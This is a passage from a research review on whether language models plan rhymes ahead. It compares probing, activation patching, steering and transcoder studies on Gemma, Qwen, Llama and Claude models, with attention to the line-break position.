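The words "sun and" clearly favour "rain", and the regeneration test detects this. In the licensing test, steering is strong enough to produce "every pain" as well, so the two versions look almost equally suitable. A negative result in the licensing test may therefore mean that steering hides the words' contribution.

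The regeneration test is easier to pass. A model that selects the rhyme two or three words before the end can write "sun and", which makes "rain" likely, without planning the rest of the line. Topic could also raise the score. A first line ending in "light" may lead to a second line about the sky, which might often end in "night" or "bright" even if the model had not planned a rhyme. Deleting more words from the end of the line would show how far back the preparation extends. Comparing the results with lines on the same topic that were not meant to rhyme would help isolate the effect of topic.

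### Rhyme information at the line break

A model can read the rhyme from the last word of the first line, or copy the rhyme information to the line break and read it there. Ma and Rui tested which happens in 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

They first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the internal state at each position. The probes did well at the last word. In the largest model of each family, they also did much better at the line break than at the token after it. This advantage was too small to distinguish from zero in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama models. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. The researchers point out that the line break may contain rhyme information simply because the model attends from there to the last word, even if later tokens don't use that information.

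The researchers tested whether the model uses rhyme information in its internal states by patching those states between prompts with different rhymes. In one pair, the first prompt was "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the second ended in "fear". Both continued with "and hoped that". Patching from the second prompt into the first could produce "and hoped that someone would appear". They used five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each pair and layer. Patching in zeros or states from an unrelated sentence almost never produced the new rhyme.

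In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word worked well in early layers, but its effect fell sharply around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and it produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff because control of the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the line break had almost no effect in any layer, even though a probe could decode the rhyme there. None of the smaller models showed a clear effect at the line break either.

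An intervention at the right position can fail if it is made at too late a layer. By layer 30 of Gemma 3 27B, attention heads have copied the rhyme information from the last word to the line break, so changing the last word's representation after that layer no longer affects the copy.

Patching single heads at the line break had no measurable effect. Ma and Rui therefore ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word, and patched the highest-ranking ones together. Patching the top three had almost no effect, but patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions. They then used path patching to limit the change to the route from the last word through these heads to the line break. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the 63% they achieved by patching the whole internal state. Patching random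 sets of heads had no effect, nor did patching the MLPs at the line break. The 90% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs of prompts.

Gemma 3 27B seems able to plan from either the last word or the copy at the line break. Maar and colleagues prevented later positions from attending to the last word, the line break or both. The model still planned well when it could attend to one of them, but did badly when it could attend to neither. Its lines did best on the regeneration test when it could use both.

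### Models that choose the word at the end

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature at any point in the line met the criteria for planning that they had used on code. Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word. Other features responded to sounds such as "et" or to phrases expressing compulsion, such as "had to grab". The researchers conclude that these cues combine late and that the model improvises.

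*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) also found an effect just before the rhyme word, using cross-layer transcoders on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one prompt, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and amplified one for "around" at each position in turn. In Gemma, the probability of "around" rose from almost zero to 46% when the intervention was at the final position of the prompt, and stayed near zero when it was at an earlier one. The final position had the largest effect in 70% of 136 combinations of prompt and target.

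The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the Haiku finding. A July 2026 correction points out that the effective position in Haiku was the line break between the lines, and reports that the line break has no causal effect in these two models. The model predicts the rhyme word at the final position, so a feature that promotes "around" could work there without planning.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a September stress test of the Haiku experiment on open models, supports this interpretation. Even random directions had their largest effects close to the point where the model writes the rhyme, although these effects were much weaker than those of rhyme features. Intervening at the line break did not produce the target rhyme in any combination tested, and features for upcoming rhymes were not unusually concentrated there. The paper cautions that features chosen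 because they write a rhyme word can reveal a plan only if the model represents the plan through such features.

### Claude Opus 4.6

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) repeated the carrot experiment on a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its method trains two copies of a language model together, one to describe an internal state in words and the other to reconstruct the state from the description. The descriptions of the state at the line break mentioned a rabbit, along with invented details about other verses and jokes.

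To test whether this information mattered, the researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They reconstructed an internal state from each version and used the difference between the two as a steering vector, which they added only at the line break. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, at roughly equal rates.

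Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most in another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not be fully preserved in the reconstruction. The success rate is not comparable with Haiku's 70% because it comes from a single couplet and a different method.

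Opus 4.6 may also have memorised the couplet from its training data. It wrote the same second line as Haiku, and Anthropic had published that line the year before. If so, "rabbit" at the line break could be part of a remembered line. Steering would still show that this information affects the output, but not that the model worked out the rhyme itself. Testing new couplets would avoid this problem.

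### Why the verdicts differ

The studies intervened on different information, at different positions, and required different evidence of backward planning:

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Where this changed the rhyme | Evidence of backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for particular words | Line break | The line changed to suit the new word |
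| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Average state for a rhyme sound | Last word, and the line break in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Above chance on the regeneration test |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14B | Features for a rhyme sound | Last word | Little on the licensing test, some for short phrases |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | The whole internal state | Last word, and the line break in Gemma 3 27B | Not tested |
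| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Features for a later word | Immediately before the rhyme | None found |

Changing the internal state at the last word of the first line gives the weakest evidence of planning. If that word is "brick", the intervention is much like changing "brick" in the prompt. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line, using information from the first, would still pick up the new sound. To show that a model planned earlier, researchers also need evidence that the change alters the words before the rhyme so that they lead to it.

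The line break is somewhat better evidence because the model has to move the information there before the second line begins. But the line break might still hold only a copy of the last word's sound. The features in Haiku represented "rabbit", a word that did not appear in the prompt, so the model must have done more than copy what it had read.

The negative results at the line break do not rule out planning either, since a model could use the last word throughout the line and still choose its words to suit the rhyme. Searching for features that promote a particular word can also miss a plan that specifies only a sound. That limitation could help explain why Nainani and colleagues found no planning in a 2-billion-parameter model while Maar and colleagues reported it in models half that size. Jacopin also tried ordinary steering vectors on Gemma 2 2B, but they produced the target rhyme less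 than 0.5% of the time. The corrected paper limits its conclusion to the methods it tested and cites the success of Maar and colleagues.

Gemma 2 9B stores the rhyme at the line break, but the larger Llama 3.1 70B does not, so size alone doesn't determine where a model stores it. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training explains the difference.

Among the open models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B come closest to Haiku. When Maar and colleagues steered them only at the line break, the lines scored about as well on the regeneration test as when they steered at the last word. The rhyme information at the line break therefore affects the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. But in the "light" and "night" experiment, this information only partly controlled the choice of word, while in Haiku a feature for one word could change the whole line.
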